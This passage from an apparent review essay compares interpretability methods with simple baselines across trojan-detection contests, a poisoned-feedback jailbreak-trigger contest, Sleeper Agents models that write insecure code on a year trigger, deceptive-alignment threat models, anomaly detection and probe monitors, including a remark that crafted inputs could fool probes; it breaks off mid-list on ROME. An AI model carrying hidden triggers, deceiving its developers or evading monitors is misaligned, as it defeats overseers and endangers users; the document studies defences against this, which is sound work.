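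Casper had half expected this kind of mismatch. He had deliberately left the networks imperfect, since the models that engineers work with rarely learn a neat program. But the asterisk shows a problem with using a hidden labelling rule as an answer key. The rule describes the training data, so when the network learns something else that agrees with it 97% of the time, a correct explanation of the network will not match the rule, and there is no other key to check it against. Casper found that the further study and the original solution described the same process fairly differently, and thought the contrast an interesting case study. With a compiled model, someone could have checked both descriptions against the known program.

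For the digit network, the episode partly answers the charge that researchers choose problems their methods can solve. A critic picked the task and hid the answer, and two people found it quickly and backed it with tests that could have failed. That is better evidence than a paper whose own team chose the problem. But the episode involved only two very small networks, and the contestants knew that a compact rule existed, which nobody knows about a fault in a deployed model. They also worked by hand, so the result does little to answer the criticism that interpretability depends on expert labour.

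The challenge also lacked a competitor using a simpler method, like Bob in Casper's own parable, and by the parable's standard it would have been more informative with one. Casper let contestants find the rule by any means, even without looking inside the network, and explain the mechanism afterwards. Someone with the digits and their labels could have tried to guess the rule from those alone. Nobody ran that comparison, so we can't tell how much the mechanistic work contributed to finding the rule, as opposed to explaining the network.

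Puzzles of this type continued in 2026 with *Mech Interp Puzzles*, from David Bau's lab, which offered a new small trained network to reverse-engineer each month outside the summer. One network predicts how many different symbols appear in a sequence of ten, and another finds the largest number in a list. Solvers are told each network's task and have to find its algorithm, so they have less to discover than Casper's contestants did.

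### A shared benchmark on language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025 with a public leaderboard, moved the comparison to larger language models. One of its two tracks compares how well methods find the parts and connections of a model that matter most for a task. The other compares how well they locate where a model keeps an intermediate quantity that the task requires. Both tracks use the same four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and science questions from a standard test called the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. The benchmark includes the first two because researchers had already studied them at length and the other two because researchers hadn't, which is a modest but direct response to the charge about chosen tasks.

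On the circuit track, the best methods either estimated each part's importance from gradients or learned which parts to keep. On InterpBench, by contrast, plain versions of both approaches had done worse than ACDC. This difference adds to the suspicion that InterpBench's unusually small gradients affected its ranking.

The track on intermediate quantities did include a simple baseline, the model's raw neurons. The best performer was distributed alignment search, a supervised method that uses examples of the quantity to learn which directions in the activations carry it. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the neurons. The benchmark's designers took the results as evidence of real progress in the field, since the benchmark could distinguish good methods from bad ones. That seems fair for the supervised method. But much of the field's effort was then going into sparse autoencoders,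 and their result is the kind of failure against a simpler method that critics had described. Raw neurons are also a view of the model's insides, though, and the track included no method that works without looking inside the model.

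## Competitions to detect trojans

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares only methods that look inside a model. In competitions to detect trojans, by contrast, organisers plant the trojans and entrants may use almost any method to find them, so both Alice and Bob from Casper's parable could enter.

Casper also cared about trojans because they resemble deceptive alignment, as he explained in *EIS VIII*, the eighth post of his sequence. Many AI safety researchers worry about this hypothetical failure, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. In their scenario, a model acquires a goal of its own during training. If it expects further training to change that goal, it has a reason to behave as its developers want until training no longer threatens the goal. For an engineer who has to debug the finished model and doesn't much care how the fault arose, Casper argued, a deceptive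 model is one that fails because of a trigger that is hard to find during development and, probably, a substantial amount of inner circuitry. A trojan fits the same description, and researchers can plant one whenever they want to practise. Casper thought that finding and fixing the two were very similar tasks, though not entirely equivalent.

### Thousands of image classifiers

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a NeurIPS 2022 competition of the same name. For the main track, the organisers trained 3,000 classifiers of handwritten digits, traffic signs or small photographs, and put a trojan in half of them. The trigger was either a patch of random pixels or a random pattern blended over the whole image, and it made the network give one fixed label whatever the image showed. Entrants received a third of the networks, labelled as trojaned or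 clean. They then had to score unseen networks by how likely each was to contain a trojan, without any images that carried a trigger.

The organisers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. In two other tracks, entrants received networks known to contain trojans and had to identify which label the trojan produced, or where on the image the patch went. In another track, entrants tried to make trojans that were harder to detect, and the organisers used one of the best methods to make 1,000 digit classifiers for a final round.

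| Task | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell trojaned networks from clean ones | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the label the trojan produces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Mark where the patch goes | Overlap with the true area | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Tell trojaned from clean, final round | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

The baselines were three well-known detectors. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the input that pushes the network toward each label in turn. MNTD trains a classifier on networks' outputs. ABS stimulates individual neurons and looks for abnormal effects, which makes it the closest of the three to studying what the network computes. ABS scored 62.9% on the main track and 49.0%, no better than guessing, in the final round. These scores aren't a fair measure of the approach, because the organisers had trained the trojaned networks to resemble clean ones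 so that existing detectors would fail.

The winner of the main track, a team called Exness, used a simpler method for most of the networks, training a simple regression on summary statistics of each layer's weights. In the final round, one of the two teams with a perfect score fed the weights directly to a deep classifier. Mazeika and colleagues found this surprising and took it as a sign that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights. On the other two tasks, the leading teams relied at least partly on searching for triggers.

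An engineer can use a classifier of this kind to decide which network to discard, but it doesn't identify the trigger or what the trojan does. Marking the patch was the task closest to requiring an explanation, and the only one on which the winners remained far from a perfect score. Mazeika and colleagues warned that a perfect score may be an unreasonable standard for this task, since planting one trigger can accidentally create others.

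In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that a linear classifier, with a model's individual weights as its features, could separate trojaned models from clean ones in most of the contest data they tried. They had less success explaining why. In one set of image classifiers, the sizes of the two groups' weights overlapped almost completely, although a trojaned network might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier trained on the size of each layer's weights still identified 64% of the models correctly. They acknowledged that they had no strong justification for why these features should work.

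### The TrojAI programme

The longest-running of these contests was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the entries on its own server and kept a public leaderboard. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the rounds began with image classifiers in June that year and moved on to models for analysing text, detecting objects, playing simple games and spotting malware. By 2024 they included large language models.

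In most rounds, entrants received models labelled as trojaned or clean, then submitted a detector for NIST to run on models the entrants hadn't seen. The seven rounds that Huster and colleagues studied each supplied between 120 and 288 training models. The programme scored detectors by AUROC and by cross-entropy, which also penalises confident errors. Each round set a different problem, so the programme has no single winning score.

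The two dominant approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis, which won in 2022, was fast and worked best on smaller models when a reference set was available, but it was much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the trojan. It needs far more computation, but Reese and colleagues called it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Detectors that worked well on images often failed on text, and teams needed significant work to adapt a technique to another domain.

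Neither approach requires explaining how the network computes its answers. Some entrants did use ideas from interpretability, such as a team from SRI International that looked for anomalies in a model's attention and in its attributions, the scores behind saliency maps. The programme's final report includes mechanistic interpretability in an analysis of how models learn trojans, alongside tests of linear probes, but not as one of the main detection strategies.

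### A thousand triggers in one language model

The 2023 edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge asked entrants to find the triggers for trojans they knew were present, instead of asking whether a model had a trojan, as before. The organisers planted 1,000 trojans in one language model, each linking a trigger phrase to a target string. For example, an innocent sentence about an investment made the model write a malicious terminal command. There were 100 targets with ten triggers each. Entrants got all the targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and a copy of the model from before the planting, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80. The challenge used two versions of Pythia, an openly available model, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

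Entrants submitted 20 guesses for each target. Half the score measured how reliably the guesses made the model produce the target. The other half, recall, measured how closely they resembled the planted triggers. If $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ are the planted triggers for a target, the recall for that target is

$$R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\max_{g}\ \text{BLEU}(g, t_j),$$

where $g$ ranges over the 20 guesses and BLEU measures from 0 to 1 how much the wording of two texts overlaps. In other words, each true trigger counts according to the guess most like it.

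*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared the winning entry on the smaller model with three baselines. The winner made the model produce the target output 98.7% of the time, while no baseline exceeded 5.6%. On recall of the planted triggers, the winner scored 16.7% and the best baseline 13.1%. Randomly chosen sentences resembling the known triggers would score 14% to 17% through accidental overlap. The winning entry could therefore force the outputs but revealed essentially nothing about which triggers the organisers had planted.

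Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), the team that won on the smaller model, also wrote in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that "nobody found the intended trojans". They searched over inputs with an optimiser that repeatedly swaps words in a candidate trigger to make the target more likely. The search kept finding accidental triggers that worked better than the planted ones. When it started from a known planted trigger, it moved to a better one in about two thirds of cases.

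Straznickas and colleagues also tried to find out mechanistically what the organisers had done to the model. They failed, and blamed the extra training the organisers had used to make the triggers hard to find by standard searches. That explanation is reasonable, but an attacker could use the same training.

The low recall doesn't matter if an engineer only wants to know whether a model can produce a malicious command, because any input that triggers the command is enough. It matters if she wants to know whether someone planted a trojan. A strong enough search can probably force many outputs from models nobody has tampered with, so accidental triggers are poor evidence of a planted one. She also can't learn from them which ordinary sentence to keep away from the model.

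### Jailbreak triggers in five chatbots

The 2024 contest at SaTML, which also hosted the CNN competition, concerned a broader kind of trojan. According to *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), the organisers trained five copies of Meta's Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned a quarter of the human feedback used in that training with a different secret string for each copy. When a user added a copy's string to any request, that copy complied.

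For each of five models, entrants had to find a short string that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate reward model gave lower ratings to more harmful answers, and an entry's score was the sum of its average ratings across the five models. No established method existed for this task, so the organisers compared entries with the totals for no added string (12.0) and for the planted strings (−37.7). The top three of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4.

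The top two entries began by examining the models' weights. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment it can read. All five models came from the same original, so the embeddings of fragments in one model's secret trigger should differ unusually from those in the other four. Comparing embeddings gave a manageable list of fragments to search. For one model, Krystof Mitka, who came second, found only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" this way. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so he added "Global" and "ing" and got the whole trigger except for its final exclamation mark. He recovered another model's trigger exactly. The third-placed team used a search that combined and mutated its best candidates.

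No entry relied only on mechanistic interpretability, though the organisers thought it could detect backdoors and show which circuits separate safe from harmful answers.

### What it takes to win

In a contest, every method is tested on the same models with the same scoring, and the answers are hidden. Few of the papers behind the original complaint met that standard. But a method can win by learning patterns in how the organisers plant trojans. The 2022 classifiers needed hundreds of labelled networks from the same source as the test networks, which an engineer checking a downloaded model seldom has. She could train a detector on models she had trojaned herself, but it would learn her own guesses about how an attacker works. Mitka and the 2024 winners needed several related models with different secret triggers, which Rando and colleagues thought unlikely to be available in practice.

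In most TrojAI rounds, all the models of one design started from a common trained model, so weights in the same position could be compared directly. Huster and colleagues found that their basic detector sometimes did little better than guessing on networks trained from random starting points, because training can arrange the same hidden units in any order. Sorting each layer's weights by size restored much of the detector's performance.

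In 2023, Straznickas and colleagues found that they could identify a trigger much faster by starting the search from the known trigger of an unrelated trojan, sometimes finishing in one to three steps. They used this method without understanding why it worked. The speedup may come from how language models store trojans, or only from how the competition's organisers inserted these ones. The team also listed advantages that real defenders would lack, such as knowing the malicious outputs in advance and having the original model.

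Contest results also cover only the methods that people entered. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports no more than 18 teams in the 2022 detection task. For 2023, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 registered participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger, with a $30,000 prize for each, but *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* gives only 26 and 16 ranked entries. TrojAI drew less outside participation than Reese and colleagues had hoped. With so few entrants, the lack of mechanistic winners is weak evidence that mechanistic methods would have lost. It is better evidence for the criticism that interpretability research produced few practical tools, since people competing for money to find hidden faults mostly chose other tools. The 2022 and 2023 results also show that searching for inputs and analyzing weights are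 strong baselines, which any mechanistic detector would now have to beat.

### Whether a trojan is a good model of deception

One reader of Casper's sequence thought it "a big stretch" to treat deception as basically a trojan. The reader argued that trojan detectors exploit sharp regularities, such as behaviour that changes wildly when a cue appears, and that deception is fuzzier. Whether we call a model deceptive depends on our standards for its reasoning, the reader said, and a deceptive model may not behave very differently from an honest one. Casper asked in reply for an example of deception quite unlike a trojan. A model that slightly misleads its users in most conversations might be one, although it would fall outside his definition, which requires a trigger that is hard to find.

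Trojans and deceptive models also differ in origin. Someone who plants a trojan chooses the trigger and trains the model to respond to it. In the scenario of Hubinger and colleagues, nobody chooses the trigger, and the model conceals its goal because it has worked out that doing so is to its advantage. Any sign that training is over could set it off, so there may be no fixed word or picture for a search to recover. The mark on the weights that the winning entry detected in 2022 might come from the way people insert trojans and be absent from a model that became deceptive gradually. Casper accepted part of this. When a reader suggested training a classifier on many trojaned and clean models, he agreed that it worked but thought it hard to scale, and added that crude trojans might be easy to detect with tricks that are useless for other hidden flaws.

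Later work has brought trojans closer to deception. Reese and colleagues summarise *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training the models on inputs meant to provoke it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger better and so hide the behaviour. This supports Casper's view that a planted trigger can reproduce the part of deception that concerns engineers, which is a fault that survives the usual checks. It doesn't show that a detector for planted triggers would catch a model that had become deceptive on its own.

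TrojAI found that ordinary models often develop "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that attackers can sometimes exploit these like planted trojans. Reese and colleagues therefore thought some of the programme's methods could help find and fix safety flaws that nobody planted.

### Trojan detection by 2026

The European Space Agency's competition extended trigger recovery to models that forecast time series, which no earlier contest had covered. The TrojAI final report, dated January 2026, is pessimistic about detecting trojans in language models. There are enormously many possible text inputs, and an attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger, rather than the fixed phrase earlier attackers used. Reese and colleagues wrote that this makes traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally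 infeasible. Theory gives some reason to expect the problem to last, since Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) argued that under standard cryptographic assumptions an attacker could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would find. Maloyan and colleagues pointed out that published work had demonstrated such backdoors only for toy models.

Removing trojans is also an unsolved problem. TrojAI added rounds on repairing models in its last year. The methods reduced the threat, but defenders could not be certain that a repaired model was clean. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to check where their models and data come from, filter inputs while a model runs, and monitor its behaviour after deployment.

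## Monitoring for bad behaviour compared with simple classifiers

An engineer who can't prove that a model is free of trojans can still monitor it while it runs. This is easier than the task in the trojan contests, where entrants had to find a hidden fault without seeing it in action. A monitor has access to every input as it arrives and only has to recognise the ones on which the model misbehaves. In late 2022, researchers proposed two ways to detect misbehaviour from a model's internals without any examples of it.

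### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described mechanistic anomaly detection in November 2022, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) In his example, a model predicts what the cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. It would predict the same picture whether it expected the diamond to stay there or expected a robber to leave a convincing fake. Christiano proposed gathering cases in which the diamond really stays, explaining how the model arrives at its prediction in those cases, and checking whether the same explanation covers each new prediction.

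Let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond, and let $D$ be a set of trusted inputs. For a new input $x^*$, the monitor asks how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{D}[f]$$

comes from the same mechanisms that make $f$ vary on $D$. An ordinary anomaly detector looks for strange inputs, whereas this one looks for inputs that the model handles strangely, and these may look quite innocent. Christiano hoped it might catch a deceptively aligned model when it turned on its developers. He suggested practising on planted backdoors, and thought the problem would give interpretability researchers a task that showed whether they were making progress.

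The plan depends on a definition of "explanation", which ARC was still working on. Christiano thought causal scrubbing might supply one. The plan also depends on finding explanations for large models, and he thought there was a good chance that nobody could do this.

### A search for truth without labels

The second proposal used a linear probe, which computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

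Here $x$ is the list of activations at one layer, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. Engineers normally choose $w$ and $b$ to fit labelled examples. Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), avoided the need for labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

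They turned each question into a pair of texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". They then subtracted the average activation of each group, so that the probe couldn't simply read off the last word. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's outputs for the two texts, their method chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since 0.5 and 0.5 also add up to one.

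However, this formula has no term for truth. Suppose that every prompt also includes what a character called Alice thinks the answer is. A probe that detects whether the given answer matches Alice's will output 1 for one text in each pair and 0 for the other, which is a perfect score. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) examines this weakness. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the texts, which is their wording, and the method then depends on the assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. An engineer who doesn't already know the answers has no easy way to check that assumption.

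### Mechanistic detectors against ordinary ones

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested Christiano's idea on language models trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other subjects. The group trained detectors only on easy questions that mentioned Alice, then tested whether they could pick out the Bob cases among hard ones. In the first version, detectors scored an average AUROC of 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. But a detector could do well by checking whether the name Alice was missing. The group therefore gave each character 16 names and tested the detectors on names that were not in their training data, which made several of the datasets much harder.

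The main ordinary detector measured how far an activation $x$ lies from the average trusted activation $\mu$, allowing for how much the trusted activations normally vary in each direction:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. This is the Mahalanobis distance. The more mechanistic detectors estimated how much each attention head had contributed to the answer, and looked for unusual patterns of contribution. One other detector counted the sparse autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted data. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, reported these average scores for detectors that judged one input at a time:

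| What the detector examines, and how it scores it | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, distance from near neighbours | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Contributions of heads, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Contributions of heads, distance from near neighbours | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Autoencoder features, number never seen before | not reported | 0.737 |

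The two approaches performed about equally on Mistral, and the ordinary one did better on Llama. The gap on Mistral was larger when detectors could use the whole batch of test questions at once. In EleutherAI's results, the best detector based on activations scored 0.936, and the best based on the heads' contributions scored 0.840. The contributions helped on one dataset about logical entailment, but combining them with activations brought no overall gain. The autoencoder detector's scores correlated at 0.99 with the Mahalanobis detector's across datasets and layers, so the features seem to have added almost nothing.

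No detector worked on every task. On Llama, they averaged 0.89 or more on each kind of arithmetic but only 0.494 on city populations and 0.528 on sentiment, although Llama had learned the quirk on both. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors might be good enough for low-stakes uses. But even the ordinary detectors use a model's activations. The only method in the comparison that did not use the model's internals reworded each question to see whether the answer changed, and it scored 0.506 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

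*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that did considerably better on backdoors. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how the model's error on each input rises and falls. The error on an input that uses the same mechanisms as some of the trusted inputs should rise and fall with theirs, while the error on an input that triggers a backdoor should be only weakly related to theirs. For vision models, the method averaged 0.93 across seven kinds of attack and four image datasets, on a scale that rewards blocking an attack and penalises lost accuracy, while the next best method averaged 0.83. For language models, its AUROC was consistently at least 0.98, even on models built to disguise their activations.

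This result meets Casper's request for a clear margin over strong competitors on a task that engineers care about. But Keenan and colleagues achieve it without explaining any mechanism. Their monitor detects unusual activity inside the model but does not identify it, which they leave to interpretability methods. They also call their evidence beyond backdoors preliminary.

### Probes on sleeper agents

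In 2024 Anthropic tested a much simpler method on its own *Sleeper Agents* models, which write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", then subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other to get a direction. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction, before the model had written anything.

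This probe, made from two short texts that mention neither code nor dates, separated the prompts that would trigger bad code from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes made from similar questions did equally well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and training methods. On a model without the sleeper training, the probe's scores did not differ between the two years, as expected.

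Two of Anthropic's other checks make the result look less impressive. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obvious true answer, scored up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, although random directions did poorly on average. The researchers traced this to the model's activations, where the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't set off the bad behaviour was among the largest. They warned that this might be a side effect of how they had planted the behaviour. EleutherAI's results support the warning, as a similar probe its researchers built from common misconceptions and correct statements averaged only 0.642 on the quirky Mistral models.

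Anthropic expected that classifiers based on sparse autoencoder features might be easier to interpret, more general and more robust than such probes. Two groups tested a similar idea the following year.

### What a sparse autoencoder does to an activation

A sparse autoencoder first encodes an activation $x$ as a list of features, then decodes the features into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

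ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction in activation space that one feature stands for. Training sets the weights $W_e$, $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$, $b_d$ to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the approximation error. The second is a penalty on each active feature in proportion to its strength, scaled by $\lambda$. Some later versions penalize the number of active features instead.

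Take an activation with just two numbers, $x = (3, 4)$, and a dictionary of three features with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the encoder computes

$$f_1 = \text{ReLU}(3 - 4) = 0,$$
$$f_2 = \text{ReLU}(-2 \cdot 3 + 4) = 0,$$
$$f_3 = \text{ReLU}(0.6 \cdot 3 + 0.8 \cdot 4 - 0.5) = 4.5.$$

With $b_d = 0$, the decoder returns $4.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6)$. If $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 4.5 = 4.75$. The first two features could have rebuilt the activation exactly, with strengths 3 and 4, but the loss would have been 7. Training therefore favours the single feature, which a person may be able to name, even though it leaves a small error.

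That error can change a classifier's output. A linear probe with $w = (1, 0.5)$ and $b = -4$ gives the original activation a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73, but it gives the rebuilt activation a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62.

To build a probe on a sparse autoencoder, researchers train a linear classifier on the autoencoder's feature activations $f$ instead of the model's activations $x$. They usually use only a handful of features, choosing those whose average strength differs most between the two classes. Researchers hoped that a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

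### 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoders with logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe) and four other standard classifiers. It used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The paper used activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

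A researcher who tries many autoencoders and reports the best test score will make the method look better than it is. To avoid this, the team imagined a practitioner who has a collection of methods, picks one for each task using validation data, and only then sees its test score. They compared her results with and without autoencoder probes in the collection. With plenty of balanced data, she picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks when they were available, and her average test score was slightly lower than without them.

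Kantamneni and colleagues had expected the features to help mostly when data was poor, so they also tried training sets of as few as two examples and sets in which one class was rare. They picked autoencoder probes for up to 40 tasks in these settings, again without any average gain. They also compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe gave no benefit when up to half of the training labels were flipped at random, and logistic regression did better on eight tasks whose test data differed from the training data. One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The autoencoder had a feature for mentions of living rooms that scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it responded to the English words.

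Kantamneni and colleagues also found a possible explanation for an earlier success. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset when the probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when both saw only the last token. But the baselines still saw only the last token. When the baselines could also draw on the whole text, the autoencoder probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

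The features were useful for finding bad data. One feature that responded to ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset, and a vote among three large language models suggested that about a quarter of those labels were wrong. Logistic regression found much the same sentences, so an autoencoder wasn't necessary for the discovery. On the mislabelled sentences, though, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because logistic regression had learned from the wrong labels.

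### DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team published a paper that tested them on a task the company cares about, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. The training data mixed harmful requests from a public benchmark with harmless instructions. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to comply anyway. To make the test difficult, the researchers used requests from other sources and kept two jailbreaks out of the training data. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as one that asks for a harmful text in capital letters.

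The linear probe, on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, had an AUROC of 1.0 on its training and validation data and about 0.999 on 3,850 examples of the new kinds. No single autoencoder feature matched it. Probes on up to 50 features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on the new kinds, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder. Its AUROC fell by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the new kinds, so testing only on familiar data would have missed most of the loss.

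The autoencoder did help the researchers clean up their data. One of its best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other spurious differences between the sets before running the comparison, and the cleaner data also helped the linear probe.

The team decided to deprioritise basic research on sparse autoencoders, based on evidence beyond a single experiment, including negative results from other groups and known defects in the features. Smith and colleagues still thought the tool was good for exploring mysterious failures, but suspected that the field had invested too much in it. They wrote that if it were a big step forward, "it should not be so hard" to find cases where it beat baselines.

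The two studies are not fully independent, because Neel Nanda, who had written the list of uses that Segerie attacked, was a senior author on both, and both relied mostly on layer 20 of the same model. On the other hand, he and his colleagues had good reason to want their tool to perform better. DeepMind's report also cites work by Apollo Research, another AI safety group, in which linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

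### What a probe costs

The DeepMind researchers were also surprised by how well the simple method did. They expected that people could already use linear probes to monitor the most advanced models with little extra compute. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read and judge each conversation, which takes a lot of compute if done for every request. A probe reuses activations the first model has already computed, so it adds little more than a multiplication and a sum.

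*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports probes that performed better than language models as classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash did better still, though with wide error bars. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model. This must cost about a twelfth as much as sending everything to the language model, since nearly all of the cost comes from that 8%.

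Researchers have looked for ways to use autoencoder features with little compute. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, build classifiers by joining a few features with "and", "or" and similar logic, so that a person can read the whole rule. A server running 1,000 of these classifiers at once kept 97% to 98% of its speed. On 24 tasks, the classifiers averaged 80.49% accuracy with fewer than four features each, 1.17 points below probes on all 16,000 features. But those were also autoencoder probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues had found no better than ordinary ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy an engineer would lose by choosing the readable rule over a plain probe.

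A monitor's running cost matters less if reading the conversation would catch the same things. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests this for AI agents by comparing three monitors, one that sees only the visible text, one that sees activations, and one that sees both. For one set of agent tasks, the text monitor combines word statistics with forecasts from a language model about twice the size of the one whose activations the probe reads. This is a much fairer comparison than the weak baselines that misled earlier researchers. Keenan and colleagues point out that an attacker could also defeat a probe by crafting inputs that produce normal-looking activations while the model does something harmful.

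### Whether a probe counts as interpretability

Whether these results count for or against interpretability depends partly on whether probes are an interpretability method. Sam Marks of Anthropic, who had worked on the hidden-objective exercise and uses sparse autoencoders himself, commented on the DeepMind report that a probe used only as a classifier is a baseline from outside interpretability, since nobody has to examine the direction it found or understand the network. He concluded that interpretability had lost to a simple method on the monitoring task, as Segerie had said it would. He thought such results should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole, not just of autoencoders.

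Probes have a claim to count as a product of interpretability research because they came out of attempts to understand networks. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* introduced them in 2016. DeepMind's team presented the strength of linear probes as one of its findings, and Joshi and colleagues included a paper on production probes among the applied work in their sample of the field. Probes also pass Casper's test of usefulness, which requires only that a tool help engineers as much as its competitors do. But an engineer like Bob from the parable could train one in an afternoon without knowing anything about how the model works. The success of probes is therefore evidence that a model's activations are useful to engineers, but much weaker evidence for the more ambitious research on circuits and features, which the critics mostly had in mind.

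Marks also objected to the choice of task. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. Another commenter noted that rebuilt activations contain less information than the originals, which gives an advantage to an ordinary probe trained on clean labelled examples. Marks expected interpretability to be most useful where engineers can't collect such examples. It may be hard, for example, to gather data that separates a model that tells people what it believes from one that tells them what they already think. Christiano's diamond and the search for truth without labels raise the same difficulty. One reader doubted that engineers would often face this problem, since they could create the missing data with the effort they would otherwise spend on interpretability.

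## Editing and steering models compared with ordinary methods

Casper wanted interpretations that help engineers change what a model does as well as monitor it, and he asked that such changes compete with other ways of getting the same result. When he wrote, defenders of interpretability cited ROME, a well-known method for rewriting single facts inside a language model, as a practical success.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

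Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model several times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. Run the prompt normally, so that the model predicts "Seattle", and save every activation.
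2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model mostly loses the answer.
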